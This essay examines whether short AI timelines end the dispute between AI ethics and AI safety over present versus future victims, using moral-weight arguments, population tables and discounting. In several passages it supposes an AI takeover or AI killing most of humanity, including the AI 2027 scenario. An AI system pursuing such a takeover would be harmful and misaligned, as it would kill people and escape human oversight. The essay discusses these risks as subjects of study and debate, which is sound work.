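# Do short AI timelines end the choice between present and future victims of AI?

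## What are the two sides, and what would it mean for the contrast between them to dissolve?

AI ethics and AI safety are two loose communities of researchers and advocates who work on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. They disagree about which harm should come first, and participants and journalists often describe this as a choice between the people AI hurts today and the people it might hurt in the future. That description fits less well as the predicted arrival of very capable AI gets closer. If an AI catastrophe happened within years, most of the people it killed would be people alive today. Some conclude that the two communities then no longer disagree about whose lives count, only about how likely a catastrophe is and when it would happen.

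The *AI ethics camp* gives priority to the harms that AI already causes, while the *AI safety camp* gives priority to preventing catastrophe from very capable AI. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, illustrates the ethics camp's worries with software that has learned from biased records, which can refuse a woman a credit card limit that it would grant to a man with identical qualifications. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, adds biased facial recognition, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in technology companies. People in the safety camp typically fear that autonomous machines could kill everyone, a danger that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on deep learning helped launch modern AI, and other prominent people have warned of.

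These camps do not cover everyone. McQue's guide also describes accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and people who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology. The safety camp is also narrower than the research field of the same name. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found much safety research on practical problems in current systems. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety researchers still tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, which they consider a mistake because bias and loss of privacy are also harms from AI.

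Still, the two literatures rarely engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from the safety literature. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and tangible harm, the safety papers with risks their authors anticipate from AI capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, meaning they neither discuss the other field's positions in any depth nor combine the two fields' concerns. Only 32 papers rejected the other side's framing outright, and ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers.

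The percentage is less precise than it looks. A language model sorted the papers, and when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored some of them themselves, their scores agreed only modestly with the model's until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own. There is also no particular reason for a paper on software bugs to discuss credit limits. The result looks more like two groups neglecting each other's work than attacking it.

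### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The usual labels for the two sets of concerns are "near-term" and "long-term", as if time were what separated them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the labels apart some years before the current dispute peaked, and they found four contrasts inside them:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
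- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further off.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on problems that researchers understand fairly well or on speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to work on harms of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

Only capabilities and impacts concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a research topic, and they suspect that tension between these motives contributes greatly to the split between the two communities.

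One of these contrasts can easily hold without the others. An algorithm already in use could entrench an inequality for generations, so a current capability can have a distant impact. An AI takeover in 2030 would combine an advanced capability with an early impact. A short timeline therefore removes the difference in dates but not the other differences. The catastrophe is still as extreme and, to a sceptic, as speculative as before. A researcher who studies biased hiring software because the harm is well documented still has that reason when somebody else's forecast moves from 2050 to 2030.

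People have already talked past each other in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume that it would arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem at that time.

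The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also no longer fit well. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI of a stated capability will arrive, and a "short" timeline here puts the date within about ten years. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that as late as 2021 such forecasts tended to run to decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 analysis, the most ambitious of that period, had a median three decades away. By mid-2024 many forecasts had shrunk to single-digit years, and Häggström proposed that people stop using "long-term" for something that many leading experts thought might happen within the decade. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to "near-term" because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future.

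Present and future harms from AI can also differ in likelihood and impact, apart from when they occur. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. For evaluation, they recommend the ordinary corporate practice of placing each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. Their illustrative grid places human extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They say that a proper analysis could move any of the entries. An organisation can then use the grid to decide whether to tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, and it can deal with a frequent harm and a rare disaster at the same time.

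The politics of risk starts with the question of who drew up the grid. Some critics hold that the choice of which risks to quantify already favours certain people's perspectives, and that measuring a risk may help to validate a future they do not want. These critics think it fair to discuss speakers' motives and the effects of what they say. One example is the *distraction argument*, the charge that attention to extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that the firmest of these critics would agree on a grid at all. If that is right, a new date or probability in one of its cells will not settle much of the dispute with them.

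### Whose interests count, and how much

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if most people survived.

Worry about existential risk often goes with *longtermism*, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. "Strong" longtermism makes it the key priority. But people can be persuaded to worry about existential risk without accepting longtermism, since extinction would also "kill them and everyone they know", as Scott Alexander's essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* puts it.

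Philosophers disagree about what would make extinction bad. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. An *impersonal view* also counts the lives of people who will exist only if certain choices are made. Suppose a catastrophe in 2032 would kill everyone. On a person-affecting view, the loss falls on the people alive at that moment, including children born between now and then, who would have existed either way. An impersonal view also counts the loss of everyone who would have been born later. If humanity would otherwise have had a long future, those people could far outnumber the eight billion now alive. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the two losses, granting that the replacement of humanity by AI would be an absolute disaster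 for the living but denying that it would be an astronomical one.

*Moral weight* is how much one person's interests count in a decision compared with another's. *Weights across time* fix how much future people count compared with people now alive. *Weights among the living* fix how much some people now alive count compared with others, and someone who gives extra weight to the worst off is using weights of this kind. A simple sum shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a decision-maker adds up expected harm as

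$$H=\sum_i p_i\,h_i\,t_i\,s_i$$

where, for each person $i$, $p_i$ is the probability of the harm, $h_i$ is its size, $t_i$ is the weight for when that person lives and $s_i$ is the weight for how badly off that person is. Set $t_i$ at 1 for anyone alive today. If every victim of a catastrophe is alive today, then $t_i$ is 1 for all of them, and two people who disagree about how to treat future generations will still get the same total. The weights $s_i$ are exactly where they were. Two people who disagree about those can agree on every probability and every date and still rank the catastrophe and the biased credit decision differently.

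Prunkl and Whittlestone mention both kinds of disagreement among the possible moral reasons for people's research priorities. One is about whether we owe something special to people alive today over people who will live later, and the other is about whether we should put the worst off in society first. They note that someone who puts the worst off first is likely to work on fairness or social justice, whatever she thinks about risks that are certain and risks that are extreme.

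### The argument in five steps

The *short-timelines argument* runs as follows.

1. An AI catastrophe is likely enough within years.
2. Its victims would mostly be people now alive.
3. Those who put present harms first do so because they give future people less weight.
4. So moral weight no longer separates the camps.
5. Only probabilities and dates remain.

The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 5. Step 3 is a claim about other people's motives, and step 5 is the claim that nothing else is left to disagree about, which is a strong claim to make about any dispute.

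Evidence that the probability is negligible, or that the date is many decades off, would refute step 1. In *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, Mekelberg reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at 10 per cent. By contrast, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* holds that warnings of existential risk from AI are sincere but wrong, though it accepts that societies spend far too little on defence against catastrophes such as pandemics. Someone who rejects step 1 because the probability is too low does little damage to the rest of the argument, because they are disagreeing about a probability, as step 5 would lead one to expect.

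The words "likely enough" in step 1 are more awkward, because how likely is enough depends on what the probability is supposed to justify. A 10 per cent chance may justify a research budget but not a halt to all development. People who weigh losses to different groups differently may also set different thresholds, so the question of moral weight can return as early as step 1.

Step 2 fails if the catastrophe comes so late that most of its victims are not yet born. It also fails for an existential catastrophe that doesn't kill people alive today but ruins their descendants' prospects. An impersonal view raises a different problem, because someone who holds it can accept the count of the dead and still say that most of the loss comes from future people never being born.

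Refuting step 3 requires critics who give future people full or nearly full weight and still put present harms first. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on the blog of the medical publisher BMJ, comes close. It grants that "the trillions of people living in the future count too" and bases its objection on people living now who lack minimally good lives, and on global inequalities of wealth and power. One post can't show what the ethics camp as a whole thinks. But Prunkl and Whittlestone had already listed several reasons for a group to work on current systems: it may want to help people alive today, think advanced AI is very distant or hard to predict, or think today's problems are as high-stakes as any future ones. Of these, only the wish to help people alive today looks like a view about how much present people count relative to future people.

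It is also a mistake to think that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count this belief among the oversimplified stories that the lack of contact between the fields can entrench. If many people in the safety camp never rested their case on future generations, then the camps disagreed less about how to weigh present and future people than the argument supposes, and there is less of a contrast for short timelines to dissolve.

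The meaning of "moral weight" shifts in step 4. Step 3 is about weight across time, but step 5 follows only if "moral weight" in step 4 also covers weights among the living, which steps 1 to 3 don't address. Bristow and colleagues give a reason to think these weights matter. They argue that, whatever probabilities researchers assign to catastrophe, the safety agenda expresses mainly utilitarian values, which aim to protect the interests of the greatest number, while the ethics agenda expresses prioritarian or egalitarian values, which direct attention to the people who carry the heaviest burdens. They infer these values from what each side works on and warn repeatedly that the two camps are stereotypes, so this is a hypothesis to test, not proof. If it is even roughly right, step 4 is true of weight across time but false of weight among the living.

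Step 5 would be false if two people could agree on the probability and the date but still disagree about what to do first. They might disagree because they weigh the interests of different living people differently, or because they differ on tractability, meaning whether work done now would help. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once said that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, which is that nobody has set foot on the planet, so nobody could work on the problem productively. That is a factual belief, but it is not about the probability of catastrophe or the date. A defender of the argument could widen step 5 to say that only factual disagreements remain. The widened version would cover Ng's view, but not disagreements about the politics of risk or about giving priority to the worst off.

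Häggström comes close to step 5 when he calls the reality of existential risk from AI a core issue in the dispute. If the risk is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, he agrees that there is a strong case for spending the resources elsewhere. If it is real, he thinks efforts to silence the safety camp are misguided. The answer surely matters a great deal, but someone who grants that the risk is real can still ask how much of the available money and attention it should get, and who goes without.

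## Who argued that AI risk needs no special concern for future generations?

Many people in the AI safety camp came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, writes that they usually joined the movement because they cared about others and liked careful, quantitative reasoning. They then met the argument that most of the beings who will ever live will probably live in the far future, and concluded that reducing existential risk was one of the main ways to help them. Zabel knew these people well because she led a team that worked to attract more of them at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work.

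The philosophical argument is older than the movement. Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone, and he thought most people were wrong to see the two outcomes as similar, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild. The journalist Matthew Yglesias says in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that the difference could come to hundreds of billions of people over the next 10,000 years.

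With numbers like these, the argument works for almost any probability and almost any date. One reader of *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* commented that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe in thirty years would leave AI among the most important problems, if the long-term future counts. That is much less clear for someone who discounts later harms by, say, 5 per cent a year. Another reader liked that the argument didn't require persuading anyone that powerful AI would arrive in ten years rather than a hundred, which mattered when few people expected it soon. Zabel thinks that existential risks used to seem less likely to arise soon, or at all, so people's views of future generations were more likely to decide whether they worked on those risks.

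Open Philanthropy's structure reflected the long-term defence. In a 2021 announcement, *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky put AI and pandemics in a "longtermist" half of the organisation, which judged grants by how far they raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future". The other half judged grants by health and wellbeing. Karnofsky dropped its earlier label, "near-termist", because it gave the false impression that this work did not value future generations. The first difference he listed between the halves was that the health and wellbeing team put more weight on evidence and track record. So in at least this organisation, funding present problems did not imply counting future people for less. This is not evidence about the AI ethics camp, but it shows that inferring such a discount from a person's priorities, as step 3 of the short-timelines argument does, is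 not safe in general.

### The case from people now alive

Neel Nanda (2022), a safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, proposed in *Post 45* leaving the moral philosophy out of introductions to the subject. He thought either of two claims would make most of the case for concern: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that pandemics and engineered pathogens have at least a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent, with high uncertainty.

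Nanda works on AI safety full-time but doesn't hold the moral views that critics often attribute to the safety camp. He is sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and has some sympathy for person-affecting views. He gives people now alive somewhat more weight than people in the near future, and significantly more than people in the distant future. He thinks these disagreements have basically no important implications for his work.

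But he said that if someone rejects his probabilities, the claims about future generations that he sets aside may become much more important. He also allowed that a reasonable person could accept his argument and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming is an even bigger problem. Step 5 of the short-timelines argument implies that such a person must have a different probability or date in mind.

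Two months later, in April 2022, Scott Alexander published the same idea in a shorter and blunter form. He had read Nanda's post, and apologised in the comments for not realising how much of it he was repeating. Alexander relied on Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. He added that others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought it might come sooner. He warned anyone under about fifty that unaligned AI, which pursues goals that conflict with ours, might kill "you and everyone you know". He presumably chose that age because a fifty-year-old in 2022 would be eighty in 2052.

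Alexander's argument required only a catastrophe within an ordinary lifetime, so his middle date of thirty years away was soon enough, and he did not need a timeline of ten years or less. He also needed an estimate of how likely transformative AI is to kill people, because Cotra's forecast estimates only when it might arrive. Nanda gave a figure for that likelihood, but Alexander wrote only "might".

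Alexander hoped this framing would focus objections on the question that most needed an answer, whether there really is a high chance that everyone will die soon. That question is close to step 5. He also hoped it would prevent the complaint that it is unempathetic not to prioritize people who are suffering now.

 

The second hope is only partly justified. Pointing out that AI endangers people alive today answers critics who object to neglecting those people for the sake of future generations, but not critics who want to help the worst off first.

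Yglesias wrote after the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had popularized longtermism. By then Cotra had brought her middle date forward to 2040. Yglesias thought it confusing to present a warning like Cotra's as a view about time horizons. He imagined a charity worker who, while studying bed nets, discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. She would need to persuade others that the parasite was real, but not convert them to the philosophy that had led her to study bed nets, since even someone who cares only about fish, the arts or her own family would have reason enough to act.

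The forecaster Eli Lifland had tested arguments of this sort and concluded that making existential risk the priority does require counting future people. Yglesias answered that the idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". He could write only so many columns about AI before he became tedious, and meanwhile he gave 10 per cent of his subscription revenue to global health. He also had not seen anyone claim to need another $75 million to carry out a plan that would probably avert extinction.

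This is a fair description of one columnist's choices, but a large funder's choices are harder. Until 2022, Open Philanthropy had given about 70 per cent of its money to health and wellbeing and 30 per cent to longtermist work. According to Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, which made the trade-offs between the two portfolios much more direct. A comment on *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* makes a distinction that Yglesias does not: nobody needs longtermism to support work against global catastrophes, but it clearly affects how a funder such as Open Philanthropy ranks that work against other things.

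Zabel described what had changed in an essay she drafted in July 2022 and published in June 2023. By then AI had overtaken people at many more tasks than a decade earlier, more credible researchers had argued for concern, and COVID-19 had shown respected institutions coping badly. Zabel guessed that if her colleagues forgot how they had come to their views and then saw the evidence of imminent danger, they would tell people about the danger rather than reinvent longtermism as the best way to recruit help. Her main evidence against her proposal was that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come to it through effective altruism.

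### How often the long term changes what people do

Alexander accepted that longtermism and a thoughtful concern for the next hundred years can disagree. He thought a longtermist might spend more on tiny increases in economic growth that compound over centuries, or on slow improvements in a civilisation's values. He also constructed a case in which the two outlooks lead to different choices between relieving poverty and preventing a nuclear war, though he doubted that real choices resemble it. In practice, he said, most longtermists expect AI to end or transform civilisation within a century, so they focus on the same few decades as everybody else who worries about AI.

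His readers found other cases, such as shelters that would let a few thousand people survive a pandemic. If only the present generation counts, a rise in the death toll from 99 to 100 per cent of the population is about as bad as a rise from 80 to 81 per cent, and money spent on shelters might save more lives elsewhere. If future generations count, the last one per cent matters more than all the rest, because those survivors could repopulate the world. One reader also pointed out that longtermists need to bring the risk down permanently, while someone concerned with people alive today needs it to stay low only for those people's lifetimes.

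These examples are more relevant to pandemics than to AI. A hostile AI that can kill 99 per cent of humanity may well be able to find the people in the shelters, and the reader who raised the point about the last survivors conceded that it wasn't very relevant to AI. Alexander's claim is therefore still fairly convincing for AI, at least when the question is whether to prevent a takeover.

### MacAskill's reply

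William MacAskill replied to Alexander at length in the comments and agreed with much of the essay. He said that he now preferred to promote the weaker form of longtermism, and that the weak and strong forms usually recommend the same actions in the present world. He also thought that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years.

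Some of his disagreement was about persuasion. He cited tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which longtermist and existential-risk messages did about equally well with educated members of the public. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" were more popular terms than "existential risk". Another commenter noticed that two of the three most successful messages were mostly about risk. David Moss later commented under Barnes (2023), *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, that Rethink had not set out to compare the approaches directly and that he did not think the answer was clear.

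MacAskill's more important argument was that people should promote their goals, not just the means that currently serve them. People persuaded to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals. By analogy, he predicted three ways a campaign built only on the fear of dying could go wrong.

The first problem is that a campaign to prevent deaths would miss other ways of securing a good long-run future. Suppose researchers work out how to make AI do what its operators want, and the operators then use it to lock in bad values permanently. This need not kill anyone, so the campaign would not address it. MacAskill thought a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way.

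His second prediction concerns people who come to see how important AI is but care only about the living. They may notice how much they would personally gain from a good outcome ("a digital immortality of bliss"), judge the risk small by comparison and become accelerationists. Another commenter had already illustrated this reasoning with deliberately absurd numbers, in which an AI has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone if we switch it on today and a thousandth of that chance if we wait a century. People who count only themselves would switch it on now, because they will be dead in a century anyway, while people who count later generations would wait. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting under Barnes, thought it plausible that someone who cares only about experiences fairly continuous with present ones would do better to speed AI up than to reduce its risks.

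This is a problem for the short-timelines argument, because its step 2 counts only the victims of a catastrophe and leaves out the other people whom caution helps or harms. Delay harms some people alive today, who will die before the benefits arrive, while many of the people whom the extra safety protects have not been born. Two people could agree on the probability and date of a disaster and still disagree about how fast to develop AI, because they weigh future people differently.

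Third, MacAskill worried that if AI progress slowed considerably over the following ten years, the near-term danger would look smaller, people drawn in by fear would move on to other things, and those who had raised the alarm would lose credibility. Progress did not slow afterwards. In 2025 the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours called it plausible that companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, by 2030. MacAskill's ten years run until 2032, so his prediction remains untested.

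Nanda replied that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about it eventually, so asking them to accept longtermism first only adds a hurdle. He also wanted people who reject longtermism to feel welcome in the field. He seems right about recruitment, but this doesn't refute MacAskill's second prediction, which is about what recruits will want once they have joined.

### The long term inside "existential risk"

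Alexander's wording is also a problem, because replacing "longtermism" with "existential risk" changes the emphasis but keeps the long term in the definition. The permanent loss of humanity's prospects counts as an existential catastrophe, so the threat can be five years away while most of what it would destroy lies thousands of years off. "Imminent human extinction" would better describe the risk that AI may soon kill everybody.

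"Global catastrophic risk" avoids this because it covers anything that could endanger billions of people, whatever happens to their descendants. Barnes objected that it hides distinctions that longtermists care about. The term groups disasters that humanity recovers from with those it does not, and it does not distinguish between a surviving humanity that achieves 1 per cent of its potential and one that achieves 99 per cent. A commenter on his post made the opposite complaint about the earlier slogans. He thought it misleading for people who take seriously only the catastrophes that leave almost nobody alive to recruit others by warning them that they and their friends might die.

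### Whether institutions followed

In 2023, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism portfolio" the "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio". Its review of 2022 still uses the old name, but by late 2023 it was advertising more than twenty jobs under the new one, which Berger (2024) uses throughout *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Zabel's old field was renamed too. The team behind Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)".

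In November 2023, Barnes listed several such changes and guessed that they were almost entirely about public relations. Zabel replied that this was mostly untrue for her, and that she had drafted her essay well over a year earlier. She said that shorter AI timelines had moved her substantially towards the new term. Michael Townsend, a researcher at the charity Giving What We Can, also denied that public relations motivated his organisation's switch from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". The new phrase was meant to include both donors who want to protect future generations and those who want to protect people alive today. These denials have limited weight because people rarely admit to acting for appearances, but Zabel's early draft is decent evidence in her favour.

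The new name did not settle how much money the risks should get. Berger's reasons for Open Philanthropy's decision to lean further towards global catastrophic risks included the fall in its assets and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, another large donor in the same field. He also said that AI now seemed more clearly set to have a vast effect on society within a few decades. Open Philanthropy's staff could accept all these reasons and still care about the distant future. A later name change even points back towards MacAskill's first worry. In *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program*, the funder replaced "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" with "Navigating Transformative AI", and mentioned work that could be described as reducing the risk of "humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes".

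80,000 Hours went further in practice, announcing in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well and would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that the charity had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but that its timeline had shortened, since AGI by 2030 was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. The shorter timeline changed the charity's plans but not whose interests it counted. It answered "No — not at all" to the question of whether the shift represented a change in values, and it still described its goal as doing the most good for others "over the long term".

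## How soon must a catastrophe come for its victims to be people alive today?

Step 2 of the short-timelines argument is that the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people alive now, in 2026. That would be true even if the catastrophe came in 2050 rather than 2030, because the world's population turns over slowly.

### The population arithmetic

Let $N_T$ be the world's population in year $T$, and let $B_T$ be the number of people born after 2026 who are alive in that year. The share of the population that is already alive in 2026 is

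$$S_T = 1-\frac{B_T}{N_T}$$

Statistics Times' *World population* puts the world's population at 8.30 billion in 2026, growing by about 69 million a year. It should pass 9 billion by 2037 and 10 billion by 2058, with growth slowing to 41 million a year by 2050. Interpolation gives about 8.57 billion people in 2030, 8.93 billion in 2036 and 9.65 billion in 2050. The United Nations (2024) projects 10.2 billion in 2100, slightly below a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

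These totals don't show how many people will have been born after today. At 130 million births a year, which is close to the recent rate, 520 million children will be born in the next four years. If about 4 per cent of them die before 2030, 500 million of the 8.57 billion people alive that year will be new, and the other 94 per cent will be people who are alive now. The same calculation works for 2036 and 2050.

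Anyone alive today who lives to 2100 will be at least 73 by then. If two-thirds of the 1.35 billion people born in the past ten years live that long, along with a third of the 1.4 billion born in the ten years before that and 100 million older people, about 1.5 billion of the people alive today will still be alive in 2100.

| Year | World population (billions) | Born after 2026 (billions) | Already alive in 2026 (billions) | Share already alive in 2026 |
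|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8.57 | 0.50 | 8.07 | 94% |
| 2036 | 8.93 | 1.25 | 7.68 | 86% |
| 2050 | 9.65 | 3.00 | 6.65 | 69% |
| 2100 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 14% |

The 14 per cent figure for 2100 is a rough guess, but no plausible survival rate would raise it to a majority. The other figures are more reliable. If births run 10 per cent higher than assumed, the share for 2030 falls by less than one percentage point and the share for 2050 by about three.

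On the same assumptions, people alive in 2026 remain a majority of the population until some time in the 2060s. So step 2 requires only that the catastrophe happen within an ordinary lifetime. In 2052, the middle date that Scott Alexander relied on, about two-thirds of the population would be people alive today.

The table also shows that about 97 per cent of people alive today will still be alive in 2030, 93 per cent in 2036, 80 per cent in 2050 and 18 per cent in 2100. Most people alive today could therefore be victims of a catastrophe in 2050, though most of those now in their eighties will have died by then.

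### People born in the meantime

A catastrophe that killed everyone in 2036 would kill about 1.25 billion children who do not exist yet. These children are not "present people", but most of their parents are alive today, so they are hardly remote future generations.

A person-affecting view counts children not yet born only if they will exist whatever anyone chooses, and that condition is harder to meet the later the catastrophe comes. A long halt to AI development would change which jobs people take, where they move and whom they meet, so by 2050 many of the children born would be different individuals from those born without a halt. Derek Parfit called the difficulty this creates the non-identity problem. Excluding all children not yet born would leave out 6 per cent of the victims of a catastrophe in 2030, 14 per cent in 2036 and almost a third in 2050.

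People born since 2026 make up a larger share of the loss if one counts years of life instead of deaths. In a catastrophe in 2050, they would all be under about 24. Suppose each of them would lose 65 years of life, and each older person 32 on average. The 3 billion young people would then lose 195 billion years, and the 6.65 billion older people about 213 billion. People alive today would be 69 per cent of the dead but would account for only slightly more than half of the years lost.

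Critics of the safety camp have limited grounds for objecting that a catastrophe's victims may not be born yet, because harms from today's AI also reach people who are not yet born. A girl born in 2029 may apply for a loan in 2050 and be assessed by a lending system that inherited its bias from one in use now. It would be odd for an advocate to give her less weight as a future victim of extinction than as a future victim of discrimination.

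### Discounting

Some people count a later harm for less because it is later. With a yearly discount rate $r$, a harm that is $t$ years away counts for

$$\frac{1}{(1+r)^t}$$

of what the same harm would count for today. At 3 per cent, which is a common sort of rate in government appraisals of public projects, this factor is 0.89 after 4 years, 0.74 after 10, 0.49 after 24 and 0.05 after 100.

Over short periods the discount factor is close to $1-rt$, so a 3 per cent rate takes off roughly three percentage points for each year of delay. If a catastrophe would kill a million people in 2030, someone who discounts at 3 per cent counts about 890,000 deaths, while someone who doesn't discount counts the full million. Discounting here has the same effect as lowering the probability of the catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8.9 per cent, and nobody's estimate of that probability is precise enough for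 the difference to matter much. If the million deaths are a century away, the person who discounts counts only 52,000 of them, about a nineteenth of the undiscounted total.

A higher rate doesn't make much difference for near dates. At 5 per cent, the factor is 0.82 after four years and 0.61 after ten, but below 0.01 after a hundred.

Delay reduces the discounted weight of a catastrophe faster than it reduces the share of victims who are alive today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a catastrophe in 2050 counts for half as much as one today, even though 69 per cent of its victims are already alive. A forecast of 2050 is therefore early enough for step 2, but discounting still matters.

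However soon the catastrophe came, people who discount the future would still disagree with people who don't about the generations who would have lived after it. If the population stayed constant for ever, a 3 per cent discount rate would make all its future years together count for about as much as 33 years at full weight, because $1/0.03$ is about 33. Someone who doesn't discount would count a future of a million years as a million. They would nearly agree about the deaths in 2030 but differ by a factor of 30,000 about the lost future.

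### What a date of years adds to a date of decades

If a catastrophe in 2050 would already kill mostly people now alive, moving the date to 2030 adds little support for step 2. The earlier date does reduce how much people can safely put off.

Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in her newsletter *Rising Tide* that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within our lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People who held this view wanted to start work straight away on safety research, international agreement and company security, because such preparations could take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced in, say, the next 30 years, and concluded that people should ignore concerns about advanced AI and focus on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions.

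Toner thinks this was a sensible debate, whoever was right. One post from 2016 took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. By April 2025, when Toner published "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", a person who expected human-level AI in the 2030s counted as having *long* timelines.

One of her readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this was true only of people in tech circles. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought people in tech might also be underestimating physics.

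The opponents Toner describes pose a problem for step 3. On her account, they put present harms first because of when the harms occur, a motive Prunkl and Whittlestone had also listed. Toner is paraphrasing these opponents, but for anyone who did reason this way, a short timeline removes the reason for the disagreement.

Suppose that adequate preparation for advanced AI takes ten years. If the danger arrives in 2050, society could spend the next 14 years on present harms alone, start preparing in 2040, and still be ready. By then it would also know much more about what the dangerous systems look like. If the danger arrives in 2030, preparation should have started in 2020. A person who gives everyone equal weight might therefore prioritize present harms if the date is 2050 but not if it is 2030, with no change in her values.

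A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people should focus on short timelines even though later dates are possible. The commenter reasons that near-term work is more neglected, that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less, and that advanced AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. A sceptic about AI risk may reject the third reason. The second seems right regardless of the risk, since advice given now about the AI systems of 2045 may be useless by 2035.

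A near date also weakens the case for slow reforms, because their benefits accrue over decades that may not come. But the effect is no larger than the probability of catastrophe. New lending rules, for example, might protect borrowers for thirty years. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies in the next decade cuts the expected benefit of those rules by at most a tenth, which is no reason to abandon them, though an 80 per cent chance would be.

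A shorter timeline also doesn't always make action more worthwhile. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, recently saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier. Even among people who fear such extreme risks, the consensus is that they are a few years away. If a disaster does come within six months, there might be enough time to stop a training run but not to finish a research programme.

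### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Most published timelines give a date for a capability, not for a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates several events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines:

- AI reaches a particular capability.
- AI has some effect on the physical world.
- AI takes over AI research, leaving humans out of the loop.
- Human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
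- AI is visibly in charge.
- Everyone is dead.

A catastrophe could come years after AI automates AI research, and it may never come. For example, *AI 2027* is a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research in 2027 and, in the worse of two endings, kills most of humanity in 2030.

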